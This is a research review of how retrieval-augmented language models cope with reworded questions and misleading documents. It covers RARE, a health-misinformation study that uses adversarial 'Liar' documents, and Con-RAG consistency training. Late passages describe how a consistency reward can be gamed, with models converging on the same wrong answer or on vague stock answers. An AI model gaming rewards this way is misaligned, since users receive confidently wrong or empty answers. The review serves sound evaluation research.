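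The tests used 500 questions from each of six datasets. GPT-5-mini and other tools rewrote every question in six ways: less formal, less readable, as a statement ("I want to know..."), as a command ("Name the..."), with spelling errors and with grammatical errors. Some of the spelling errors are severe, as in "ght childer ar the directer". Twelve volunteers also wrote two new versions each for a total of 600 questions.

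Jang and colleagues measured the answers, the cost and the decision to search:

- Accuracy is the share of answers that contain the accepted one.
- Answer similarity is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the answers to the original and the reworded question.
- Relative error measures the change in the number of searches or model calls. With c₀ calls for the original and c_v for the rewording, it is the average of |c_v − c₀| / max(1, c₀).
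- Cost consistency compares all wordings of a question. It is the average of 1 / (1 + sd/mean), where sd and mean are the standard deviation and mean of the number of calls. A score of 1 means that every wording needed the same number.
- A system is overconfident if it doesn't search for a question that it cannot answer from memory, and underconfident if it searches for one that it can.

If the original question takes two searches and the new wording takes four, the relative error is 1. The two wordings average three searches with a standard deviation of 1, so cost consistency is 0.75.

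The table shows accuracy in percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts. The figures are averages over three runs with BM25.

| Model and method | Original | Command | Less formal | Spelling errors | Human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, DRAGIN | 41.0 | 39.4 | 29.3 | 21.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Search-o1 | 20.6 | 25.9 | 21.0 | 17.3 | 13.5 |
| QwQ-32B, DRAGIN | 31.8 | 30.1 | 26.4 | 22.3 | 22.8 |
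| QwQ-32B, Search-o1 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 59.4 | 49.0 | 57.5 |

Turning a question into a command had little effect on three of the four systems and helped the fourth. Spelling errors and human rewrites lowered accuracy much more. Even with Contriever, a dense retriever, the accuracy of QwQ-32B with Search-o1 fell from 59.2% to 45.8% with spelling errors and to 43.4% with human rewrites.

The human rewrites may not all be equivalent to the originals. The volunteers had to make sure the same answer still fit, but they could leave out or simplify information. They also saw the answer, and a question that seems clear to someone who knows the answer can be vague to a system without it. The human rewrites cover only 100 questions per dataset, so their scores are also less precise.

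Answer similarity is harder to interpret than accuracy. QwQ-32B with Search-o1 was about as accurate on questions rephrased as commands as on the originals, but the similarity between its two sets of answers was only 0.56. Much of the difference between the answers probably comes from different phrasing or different wrong answers.

### Changes in the search decision and the cost

For up to 55% of questions, depending on the dataset, at least one of the two human rewrites reversed QwQ-32B's decision on whether to search. Random variation in the model's output isn't the main cause, since the rate on one dataset was 44.6% even at temperature 0, a setting that makes the output nearly the same each time.

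Many of these reversals do no harm. If the model can answer from memory, searching may only use extra resources. Spelling errors led to the highest rates of overconfidence, at most 9.4%, so skipped searches can't account for all the lost accuracy.

The most accurate system, QwQ-32B with Search-o1, was also one of the least predictable in how many searches and model calls it made. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its relative error was 0.78 to 0.88 for searches and 1.05 to 1.22 for model calls, so a new wording changed the number of model calls, on average, by more than the original number. Relative error gives more weight to increases, since going from one call to five counts as 4 while going from five to one counts as 0.8. Jang and colleagues also generated the answers at temperature 0.7, so asking the same question twice would probably produce some variation too.

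The average number of searches changed much less. With Contriever, the same system averaged 4.93 searches for the original questions, 4.96 for the human rewrites and 4.40 for questions with spelling errors. Increases for some questions and decreases for others largely cancelled out. An operator could still predict the total number of searches for a large set of questions, but could not predict how many a single question would need.

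When a question needs several searches, a small difference at the start can grow in later searches. One question asks which of two films, *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* or *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, had the director who was born earlier. Given a human rewrite that misspelled a title, the model wrote almost the same first two searches as it did for the original. By the fourth, it was searching for the director of a Korean film called "harvest 3000 years" and found no relevant evidence.

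Jang and colleagues describe this as a causal chain in which human wording leads to different searches, which miss the right documents and produce wrong answers. For Search-o1, the less similar the searches were, the more the retrieved documents differed (a rank correlation of −0.75). The other links were much weaker, with correlations of −0.35 between search similarity and failure to find the right documents, and −0.20 between such failures and the change in accuracy. Different searches may explain part of the loss, but these correlations do not establish how much.

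### Whether larger models are steadier

Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more accurate but not more robust. Their comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, because Llama 3.1 8B and QwQ-32B come from different families and QwQ is trained for reasoning. The results also depend on the method. With DRAGIN, Llama lost 48% of its accuracy to spelling errors and QwQ lost 30%, but with Search-o1, Llama lost 16% and QwQ lost 21%.

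*Out of Style* provides better evidence because it tests small and large models from the same families. The table shows the relative loss of accuracy for the smallest and largest models in each family, averaged over the four datasets.

| Rewrite | Gemma 2, 2B and 27B | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Qwen2.5, 3B and 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | 28.3% and 26.3% | 30.0% and 26.8% | 30.1% and 26.2% |
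| Typing errors | 12.8% and 9.9% | 14.3% and 11.6% | 16.2% and 11.4% |
| Less formal | 14.3% and 12.1% | 11.9% and 12.4% | 12.7% and 11.6% |
| Less readable | 17.9% and 12.1% | 15.2% and 15.7% | 19.6% and 13.8% |
| More polite | 6.7% and 4.9% | 6.1% and 6.7% | 9.4% and 8.3% |

The larger Gemma and Qwen models were steadier for every kind of rewrite, though usually by only a few points. The larger Llama model was steadier only for translation and typing errors. Cao and colleagues state that the loss from translation grows with model size, but it did so only on PopQA, by less than one point. On the other three datasets, the loss shrank in all three families.

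All these generators used the same retriever, which probably limits how much size can help. A larger model may understand a badly worded question better, but if the retriever has missed the right passage, the model can answer only from memory or from clues in the other passages.

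## Changing the question and the documents together: RARE

The tests of typing errors, tone and paraphrase changed only the question, and most tests of conflicting documents changed only the documents. Some errors appear only when both change.

Suppose every page about the Aldmere Museum names Ruth Amado as its director, and a system answers correctly whether a user asks for the "director" or asks who "runs" the museum. Someone then adds a page stating that Clara Voss runs the museum. A retriever that matches words may return this page only when the question contains "runs", so the answer could change to Voss only when the new page and the new wording occur together.

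Tests by Perçin and colleagues suggest that real retrievers can react this way. A generator can too, if it favours the page whose wording matches the question's. In both cases, the effect of rewording the question depends on the documents, which is called an interaction.

### Generating questions from a graph of facts

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, combine both kinds of change in one benchmark. On its website, Zeng and colleagues list 527 documents: 199 annual reports of US companies, 114 economic surveys by the OECD, and 214 reports on housing programmes funded by the US government. An automated procedure turned them into 48,295 questions, of which 6,000 are for testing:

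1. A program splits the documents into passages of about 600 tokens without cutting through paragraphs or tables.
2. GPT-4.1 extracts facts as triples of entity, relation and entity, and copies the sentence that supports each one. An embedding model merges relations with similar meanings, such as "manufactures" and "produces". Together the triples form a knowledge graph, a network in which facts that share an entity are connected.
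3. A program searches the graph for four patterns. A single-hop pattern is one isolated triple. A chain has two or three triples, each starting with the entity that ended the last. A star has several facts about one entity, and an inverted star has several entities that all connect to the same one.
4. A language model writes a question and an answer for each pattern.
5. Claude 3.5 Haiku rates how natural, clear and correct each pair is on a scale of 1 to 5. Only pairs that score above 3 on every count stay in the benchmark.

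One single-hop question asks for Luxembourg's inflation rate in 2023, which was 2.9%. A multi-hop question asks which tax plan would cut the main driver of transport emissions. It combines the facts that a fuel-tax plan would reduce reliance on combustion-engine cars and that this reliance drives transport emissions. The question doesn't mention cars, so in principle a system needs both facts to answer it.

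This question nearly gives away its answer. It asks for a "forward-looking tax trajectory", and the answer is "forward-looking fuel-tax trajectory". Because the procedure needs no human reviewers, Zeng and colleagues can easily rerun it on new documents, but only a language model checks for such flaws before questions enter the benchmark.

### What RARE changes and how it scores the answers

Each question has four variants: one with altered characters, one with altered words (typing errors or synonyms), one with different grammar but the same meaning, and one with irrelevant information added. The variant with different grammar is the closest to a true paraphrase.

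The changes to the documents separate a passage's wording from its content.

| | Contains the answer | Lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | The correct passage | The same passage with the answer deleted |
| Different wording | The passage translated into another language and back | No constructed version |

Zeng and colleagues also use real search results, taking the top three passages from each of three embedding models. These passages can belong in any cell of the table. None of the constructed changes adds a false answer, and deleting the answer produces a noise document, not a misinformation document. RARE therefore tests contradictions between documents only where the search results happen to contain them.

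The correct response depends on what the model can do without documents:

- If the model answers the question correctly without documents, it must also answer correctly with any document.
- If it does not, it must answer correctly when the documents contain the answer and otherwise reply "no such info".

Let f(q', d') be 1 if the response to question q' with documents d' follows this rule, and 0 if it does not. RARE has four scores:

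Overall robustness = (1 / (|Q| · |D|)) · Σ Σ f(q', d'), over all q' in Q and d' in D

Query robustness = (1 / |Q'|) · Σ f(q', d_correct), over all q' in Q'

Document robustness = (1 / |D'|) · Σ f(q, d'), over all d' in D'

Retrieval robustness = (1 / |R|) · Σ f(q, r), over all r in R

Q contains the original question q and its variants, while Q' contains only the variants. D contains every version of the documents, including the correct passage d_correct, and D' contains only the altered ones. R contains the results from the three embedding models.

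Only the overall score covers cases in which both the question and the documents change, and it averages them with all the other cases. Suppose system A is right 80% of the time with the original question and documents, 60% when either changes and 40% when both do. System B scores 80%, 70% and 20%. Both average 60%, but A loses 20 points for each change, whether or not the other is present, while B loses 10 points for either change alone and 60 for both. RARE's four averages don't reveal this interaction, which shows up only in the separate scores for each pairing of question and documents.

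The formula also uses the same D for every wording of the question. RARE can therefore measure whether rewording changes how the generator treats a given document, but not whether it moves a misleading document to the top of the retrieval results.

The scoring rule also conflicts with the prompt, which tells every model to answer strictly from the documents. If the passage about Luxembourg no longer contains the inflation figure, "no such info" counts as correct only for a model that couldn't give the figure from memory. A model that follows the prompt therefore loses credit on questions it could have answered from memory. On the website, Zeng and colleagues describe the questions as impossible to answer through memorisation alone. If so, this problem would affect few of them.

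### Scores by model and type of question

The table shows the results for nine generators. A score of 1 would mean that every response followed the rule.

| Model | Query | Document | Retrieval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 | 0.427 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.583 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.584 | 0.490 | 0.583 | 0.555 |
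| Qwen3-14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.631 | 0.469 | 0.592 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.563 | 0.363 | 0.567 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 | 0.542 |

Query robustness rose with model size in all three families, but document robustness did not rise consistently, since Qwen3-32B scored lower than the 8B and 14B versions. Every model scored lower on document robustness than on query robustness. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini scored even lower on retrieval robustness, although Zeng and colleagues call documents the universal weak point.

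The query and document scores also measure different skills. The correct passage is always present in the query test, but half of the constructed document changes delete the answer, so a model often has to abstain. If GPT-4.1 handled translated passages as well as it handled reworded questions, its document score of 0.438 would mean it scored only about 0.23 on passages without the answer. Zeng and colleagues report that models struggled considerably with such passages. Much of the weakness may therefore be a failure to abstain rather than sensitivity to how a document is worded.

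Altering words lowered performance the most of any change to the question. Models scored higher on single-hop questions than on multi-hop ones in most settings, and the gap was larger for smaller models. But multi-hop questions are harder to begin with, so their lower scores don't show that the changes hurt them more. Models did best on the company reports and worst on the economic surveys.

The automatic grading may also contain errors. If a response doesn't contain the reference answer word for word, an embedding model compares the two, and a similarity above 0.9 counts as correct. A wrong percentage could be similar enough to the right one to pass, which matters in a benchmark full of numbers.

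### Health questions that assume an answer

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli et al., 2025) reports scores for each pairing of question and document, so readers can check for an interaction between the two. It uses 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs public tests of search systems. Human assessors had labelled web documents for each question as helpful (correct and credible) or harmful (contrary to the medical evidence).

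The study adds six kinds of adversarial document, which a language model wrote to mislead. The model produced two kinds by rewording harmful documents and one by inverting the facts in helpful ones. It produced two more by imitating examples of harmful documents, taken either from the same question or from other questions. For the last kind, called Liar, the model received only the question and the false position to defend.

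Each question has three framings, which Amirshahi and colleagues call neutral, consistent with the truth and inconsistent with the truth. The neutral version might ask whether Dupixent can treat eczema, which it can. In the consistent version, the user says "My doctor told me that" it can and asks how it works. In the inconsistent version, the user has heard the claim but adds "I don't believe that. Right?" For treatments that don't work, the doctor template becomes the inconsistent version and the disbelieving template becomes the consistent one.

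These leading questions are not paraphrases, because each takes a claim for granted. If a user asks how a useless remedy works, a good response has to correct that assumption first, so it should differ from the response to a neutral question. Only the medical facts should stay the same. Besides making different assumptions, the templates cite different sources, one a doctor and the other hearsay.

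Six models answered the questions, seeing one document at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether each response took the correct position, and its labels agreed closely with GPT-4o-mini's (kappa of 0.90 for the COVID-19 questions and 0.82 for the others). The table gives the percentage of correct responses from GPT-4.1.

| Document | Other treatments: consistent | Neutral | Inconsistent | COVID-19: consistent | Neutral | Inconsistent |
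|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 88.9 | 66.7 | 90.8 | 86.3 | 90.8 |
| Helpful | 97.4 | 98.2 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 92.8 |
| Harmful | 50.9 | 37.7 | 32.6 | 79.4 | 70.3 | 67.9 |
| Harmful, rewritten | 71.2 | 60.7 | 59.9 | 89.7 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| Facts inverted | 39.7 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 85.5 | 78.8 | 75.2 |
| Imitation, same question | 7.4 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 55.0 | 39.9 | 34.7 |
| Liar | 1.7 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 31.1 | 19.2 | 15.6 |

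The document mattered much more than the framing. On neutral questions about other treatments, a helpful document added 9 points, a harmful one took away 51 and a Liar document took away 85. Switching from the consistent to the inconsistent framing took away 26 points without documents, 4 with a helpful document and 18 with a harmful one.

Models resisted misleading documents better on the COVID-19 set. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest this is because developers trained them more heavily against misinformation about the pandemic, but the two sets also differ in their questions and the kind of web pages they use.

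They also conclude that accuracy is always highest with the consistent framing and lowest with the inconsistent one, but their tables contain exceptions. With helpful documents on COVID-19, Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 88.6% of the time with the consistent framing, 92.8% with the neutral one and 94.8% with the inconsistent one.

### Telling an interaction from two separate effects

Four of GPT-4.1's scores on other treatments are enough for a basic test.

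| | Consistent question | Inconsistent question | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful document | 97.4% | 93.0% | 4.4 points |
| Harmful document | 50.9% | 32.6% | 18.3 points |

If the effects of framing and document simply added together, framing would lower the score by 4.4 points in both rows, and the bottom-right score would be 50.9 − 4.4 = 46.5%. The actual score is 13.9 points lower, so the two effects interact when measured in percentage points.

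The leading question had a slightly larger effect with the helpful document than with the harmful one when the effect is measured in odds instead of percentage points. With a helpful document, wrong answers rose from 2.6% to 7.0%, which multiplies the odds of an error by 2.8. With a harmful document, they rose from 49.1% to 67.4%, which multiplies the odds by 2.1. The interaction in percentage points arises because GPT-4.1 was almost always right with helpful documents, and near 100% accuracy even a large change in the odds moves the score by only a few points.

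The points are useful to an operator who wants to know how many users will receive wrong answers, and on that scale leading questions do the most damage when the documents are bad. The odds are a better guide to whether a leading question makes the model more susceptible to a harmful document, and they show no sign of this for GPT-4.1.

The evidence of an interaction is stronger for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the COVID-19 questions. Going from the consistent to the inconsistent framing lowered its score from 95.8% to 95.3% with helpful documents and from 84.4% to 64.5% with harmful ones. The odds of an error rose by a factor of 1.1 with helpful documents and 3.0 with harmful ones, so the effect was larger with harmful documents in both percentage points and odds. But the model made only eight or nine errors with helpful documents in each framing, so the factor of 1.1 is very uncertain.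 The documents also concern just 22 questions, so the hundreds of tests are not independent.

### Adding helpful documents to the same context

On consistent questions about other treatments, adding a helpful document to the context restored less than half of the accuracy GPT-4.1 lost to a Liar document. The model was right 92.5% of the time without any documents and 1.7% of the time with a Liar document alone. With both documents, it was right 39.1% of the time when the helpful one came first and 45.0% when it came second.

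Amirshahi and colleagues found that order made little difference, but the second position was 6 to 8 points better in all three comparisons they describe in detail.

Larger contexts gave more extreme results. With eight helpful passages followed by two misleading ones, GPT-4.1 often scored 100%, and framing hardly mattered. With eight Liar passages followed by two helpful ones, it correctly answered 4.3% of the consistent questions about other treatments and none of the inconsistent ones. The larger group always came first, so this test doesn't separate the effect of the number of passages from the effect of their order. The percentages are also consistent with samples of only 23 questions about other treatments and 16 about COVID-19, in which one answer changes the score by 4 to 6 percentage points.

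In a more realistic test, a reranker chose the ten best passages for each question from all the documents. On average, more than nine of the ten were adversarial. For other treatments, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 17.3% of consistent questions, 13.0% of neutral ones and 4.3% of inconsistent ones. Amirshahi and colleagues take this as evidence that retrieval is the main bottleneck. But about 78% of the documents in the collection were adversarial, with six for every helpful one, so a random choice would also have filled most of the context with them.

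Each set of ten passages stayed the same for all three framings. In a working system, the words of a leading question would also reach the retriever. If a user writes that a doctor recommends zinc in pregnancy, the retriever might return more pages that recommend it, and the generator would then receive both a false assumption and worse evidence. To measure this, researchers would have to rerun the retriever for each framing and compare the answers with those from the original passages.

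## Training for the same answer to every paraphrase: Con-RAG

In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards*, Hamman, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use true paraphrases of a question instead of leading questions, and rerun the retriever for each one. They measure how much the documents and answers change, then train the generator to give every paraphrase the same answer. They call the trained system Con-RAG. Stable-RAG trains a generator to ignore the order of a fixed set of passages, whereas in Con-RAG the passages can differ between paraphrases.

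### Where the inconsistency arises

Let D_i be the documents retrieved for paraphrase p_i, and D the documents retrieved for the original question. Each measurement is an average over all pairs of paraphrases:

Retriever consistency = average of |D_i ∩ D_j| / |D_i ∪ D_j|

Generator consistency = average of sim(f(p_i, D), f(p_j, D))

End-to-end consistency = average of sim(f(p_i, D_i), f(p_j, D_j))

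Retriever consistency is measured by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of documents two sets share divided by the number of distinct documents across both sets. Suppose a retriever returns five documents for each of three questions about the Aldmere Museum.

| Paraphrase | Documents |
|---|---|
| Who is the director of the museum? | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Who runs the museum? | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| Who is in charge of the museum? | 1, 2, 6, 8, 9 |

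The sets for "director" and "runs" share three of their seven distinct documents, a Jaccard overlap of 0.43. "Runs" and "in charge" also score 3/7, and "director" and "in charge" score 2/8. Retriever consistency is the average of the three scores, 0.37. Jaccard overlap looks strict because two sets of five documents that share three score only 0.43.

The other two formulas use sim, a measure of similarity between two answers. Hamman and colleagues measure agreement in wording with BLEU, a score from machine translation, and agreement in content with an LLM judge. BLEU-1, the simplest form of BLEU, is the share of an answer's words that also occur in the other answer. If the answer is shorter than the other, the score is multiplied by exp(1 − r/c) to penalize brevity, where c is the answer's word count and r is the other's.

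BLEU-1 measures word overlap, so it can score an answer with a different meaning above one with the same meaning. Against the answer "Ruth Amado is the director of the Aldmere Museum", "Ruth Amado runs it" scores only 0.14, because two of its four words match and the penalty for its short length multiplies that fraction by 0.29. "Peter Lind is the director of the Aldmere Museum" scores 0.78 because seven of its nine words match, even though it names a different person.

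The judge is also limited because it is given the two answers without the question. For short answers, it is told to check only whether they are consistent, so it could accept two different but compatible statements.

The table shows the results in percent for an untrained system with Llama-3.1-8B. TriviaQA has trivia questions with short answers, and ELI5 has open questions that call for an explanation.

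| Dataset | Retriever | Generator, words | Generator, content | End-to-end, words | End-to-end, content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 67.3 | 88.5 | 53.0 | 77.8 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 53.7 | 71.9 | 42.5 | 62.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4 | 48.4 | 76.4 | 38.5 | 65.5 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 44.4 | 69.7 | 27.9 | 48.2 |
| ELI5 | 27.1 | 15.1 | 74.2 | 8.6 | 62.8 |

On ELI5, the two similarity measures differ widely because long answers with the same content rarely share their wording. Retrieving documents separately for each paraphrase lowered agreement in content by 9 to 22 points, but the generator often changed its answer even when every paraphrase had the same documents.

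Average accuracy did not reflect most of this inconsistency. On TriviaQA, exact match was 56.0% for the original questions and 55.0% for the paraphrases, although 22% of answer pairs disagreed. This stable accuracy depends on careful paraphrasing, since the model that paraphrased short-answer questions was also given the correct answer. Without the answer, it changed a question about someone's nationality into one about ethnic background. Exact match on HotpotQA was 37.0% for the original questions, 36.4% for paraphrases written with the answer and 27.4% for those written without it. Users reword questions without knowing the answer, so 27.4% may be closer to ordinary use.

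### Group relative policy optimisation

Con-RAG uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. To tell whether a reward is high or low for a given question, the training needs a baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second model. GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest of the group. The advantage of answer i, with reward r_i, is

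A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / sd(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model correctly names Amado three times and wrongly names Lind once. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each "Amado" has an advantage of 0.58 and "Lind" has −1.73. If all four answers were the same, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question.

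Training then maximises the average over the group of the following expression, in the form given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · KL

Here ρ_i is the answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability when it was sampled. Making "Amado" more likely increases ρ_i and therefore the objective, but the clip function limits ρ_i to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, as in Con-RAG, raising an answer's probability by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further. The last term penalises the model for moving away from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

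### Rewarding agreement between paraphrases

In the usual form of GRPO, each answer has its own reward, such as whether it is correct. Similarity belongs to a pair of answers, so Con-RAG has to turn it into one number per answer. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) deals with the same problem for spatial reasoning. Con-RAG solves it by averaging:

1. Llama-3.1-70B writes six paraphrases of each training question.
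2. The retriever returns five passages for each paraphrase.
3. The generator samples four answers to each paraphrase, using that paraphrase's passages. This gives 24 answers.
4. Each answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers given to the other five paraphrases. If o_ij is answer j to paraphrase i,

   r_ij = average of sim(o_ij, o_uv), over all paraphrases u ≠ i and all their answers v

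5. If the correct answer is known, its F1 with o_ij is added to the reward:

   total reward = α · r_ij + γ · F1

Both weights are 1, except for long answers, where γ is 0 and the model learns from agreement alone. GRPO updates the generator with these rewards.

Con-RAG measures similarity with BLEU-1 for short answers and BLEU-2, which also counts pairs of neighbouring words, for long ones. The false match between the sentences about Amado and Lind would inflate this reward, but it matters less if the generator writes only a name, because "Ruth Amado" and "Peter Lind" have no words in common.

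Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when the rewards are closer together, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes for GRPO in general. Four answers with similarity rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.78 get the same advantages as the three Amados and one Lind, even if the last answer differs only by a synonym.

Comparing each of the 24 answers with all 20 answers to the other paraphrases takes 480 comparisons per question. The approximation draws three other paraphrases at random and one answer from each, reducing the comparisons to 72. On Natural Questions, even a single comparison per answer worked nearly as well. End-to-end content consistency was 60.5%, against 59.8% in the most thorough setting, although generator consistency was lower, at 70.8% against 76.2%. Hamman and colleagues report the saving as a drop in graphics-card power from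 492 to 441 watts. Power alone doesn't determine how much energy training uses, because that also depends on how long it runs.

### Short answers, with the correct answer in the reward

The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning means ordinary supervised training on the paraphrases and their correct answers. Relaxed match counts an output as correct if it contains the correct answer anywhere. Consistency means agreement in content.

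| Dataset | Method | Exact match | Relaxed match | Generator consistency | End-to-end consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Ordinary RAG | 56.0 | 74.0 | 88.5 | 77.8 |
| | Fine-tuning | 24.0 | 29.0 | 81.2 | 58.2 |
| | Con-RAG | 77.0 | 83.0 | 93.0 | 91.3 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary RAG | 37.0 | 42.0 | 71.9 | 62.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 39.7 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 70.5 |
| | Con-RAG | 45.0 | 48.0 | 88.2 | 73.6 |
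| MuSiQue | Ordinary RAG | 8.0 | 12.0 | 69.7 | 48.2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 22.0 | 23.0 | 79.8 | 69.3 |
| | Con-RAG | 23.0 | 25.0 | 92.7 | 72.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Ordinary RAG | 28.0 | 37.0 | 76.4 | 65.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 33.0 | 33.0 | 83.3 | 66.2 |
| | Con-RAG | 39.0 | 40.0 | 95.5 | 77.8 |

Two other baselines, which added worked examples or step-by-step reasoning to the prompt, raised end-to-end consistency by at most 5.5 points and sometimes lowered it.

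Con-RAG made answers more consistent on every dataset. Exact match overstates its gains in accuracy, because training also teaches a model to give the bare answer. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match rose by 11 points but relaxed match rose by only 3, and the prompt with step-by-step reasoning had a slightly higher relaxed match (41.0%) than Con-RAG.

Part of Con-RAG's improvement over ordinary RAG comes from training on each dataset. On MuSiQue, fine-tuning nearly matched Con-RAG's accuracy and achieved most of its gain in end-to-end consistency. Con-RAG's lead over fine-tuning was much larger on TriviaQA, but fine-tuning there cut accuracy to less than half the untrained model's, which suggests the baseline was poorly tuned.

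A test with the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA separates the two parts of the reward.

| Reward | Exact match | Relaxed match | Generator consistency | End-to-end consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0 | 58.0 | 87.5 | 73.0 |
| Similarity only | 51.5 | 59.0 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| F1 only | 54.0 | 60.4 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Similarity and F1 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 89.5 | 81.8 |

Rewarding similarity alone raised exact match by 9.5 points but relaxed match by only 1, so the model mainly learned a more concise format. Combining this reward with one for correct answers raised relaxed match about 8 points above what either achieved alone. This is the best evidence that rewarding agreement between paraphrases helps beyond rewarding correct answers.

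### Long answers, without a correct answer in the reward

An LLM judge decides whether each long answer is factually correct. The longest answers in training had 64 tokens, so "long" means a few sentences. Each cell gives ordinary RAG first and Con-RAG second.

| Dataset and generator | Judged accuracy | Generator consistency | End-to-end consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0 → 78.0 | 74.2 → 80.8 | 62.8 → 72.7 |
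| ELI5, Qwen-2.5-3B | 38.0 → 58.0 | 62.3 → 67.5 | 35.3 → 42.8 |
| Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 → 59.0 | 68.2 → 75.5 | 53.2 → 59.3 |

Consistency rose in all three tests, but the changes in accuracy are hard to attribute to the reward. The largest gain, Qwen's 20 points on ELI5, started from a 38% baseline that may be unusually low. Raising the untrained model's temperature from 0 to 0.5 lifted its accuracy to 52%. Accuracy was also 49% after a run that rewarded only exact matches between answers. The model should have learned very little from that run, because two sampled answers of several sentences almost never match exactly.

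Most of the accuracy figures are whole percentages, which would be consistent with tests of 100 questions each. If the tests were that size, Llama's gain on ELI5 amounts to four questions and its loss on Natural Questions to two.

Hamman and colleagues also compared Con-RAG on Natural Questions with ordinary GRPO that rewarded BLEU similarity to a reference answer. The reference-based version had a judged accuracy of 52.0%, lower than both Con-RAG and the untrained system. Its wording did move closer to the references, as ROUGE, a measure of shared words, rose from 26.9 to 37.4. Hamman and colleagues suggest that agreement between paraphrases is a more effective training signal than a single reference. The result could also mean only that rewarding a model for copying a reference's words is a poor way to teach it facts.

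### Agreeing on a wrong answer

A reward for similarity doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. Suppose that three quarters of the answers to the other paraphrases name Peter Lind, because the retriever keeps returning the old travel guide. An answer of "Lind" then earns about 0.75 and "Amado" about 0.25. If one paraphrase produces three Lind answers and one Amado, the advantages are 0.58 for Lind and −1.73 for Amado, the reverse of the earlier example, so training makes the wrong answer more common.

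In research on mathematical and scientific reasoning, models are often trained with a reward for matching the most common answer among their own attempts at a problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives a model towards whichever answer it already finds most likely, right or wrong. In the experiments of *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the reward rose suddenly while accuracy collapsed, and the model ended up giving nearly the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples in which a model worked out the correct result and then answered 0, because all its other attempts also gave 0.

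Adding F1 to the reward protects against this, provided the model produces a correct answer at all. With equal weights, a fully correct answer receives at least 1 from F1 alone, while an answer that shares no words with the correct one receives at most 1 from similarity.

Without F1, Con-RAG depends on two weaker safeguards. The first is that paraphrases bring in different documents, so an error from one set of passages is less likely to recur. *Co-rewarding* (2025) supports this idea from another field. Training stayed stable when an original question and a rephrased version supervised each other, while majority voting collapsed. This safeguard fails if every paraphrase retrieves the same false page. The second is the KL penalty, which Con-RAG uses for long answers with β = 0.05. Training with the penalty didn't collapse in the tests, but they don't show what would have happened without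 it. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without correct answers works.

The published scores can be used to estimate roughly how often paraphrases lead to the same wrong answer. Two answers can't both be right more often than the average answer is right. On MuSiQue, 72.3% of Con-RAG's answer pairs agreed but only 25.0% of its answers contained the correct one, so at least 47% of pairs agreed on a wrong answer. For ordinary RAG the minimum is 36%. This calculation assumes that accuracy is the same for paraphrases as for original questions, and that the judge and the answer matching make no errors. Because both figures are minimums, the true increase from ordinary RAG to Con-RAG could be smaller. Still, much of the agreement on this dataset is on wrong answers, even though the reward included F1.

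Hamman and colleagues accept that Con-RAG can be consistently wrong, but argue that this is better than being unpredictably wrong. That holds for a user who asks once, but getting two different answers gives a user who asks again a reason to check, and training for consistency can remove this warning.

The model could also earn the reward by giving vague answers, because "it depends on several factors" fits almost any paraphrase. To test for such shortcuts, the researchers trained Llama on one long-answer dataset and tested it on the other. When trained on Natural Questions and tested on ELI5, it matched the untrained system's accuracy (74.0%) and raised end-to-end consistency from 62.8% to 69.5%. When trained on ELI5 and tested on Natural Questions, its accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.0% and its consistency rose from 53.2% to 56.8%. These results are evidence against the model having memorised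 stock answers to one dataset. They are weaker evidence against general vagueness, because vague answers would work on any dataset and a judge of factual correctness might not penalise them.

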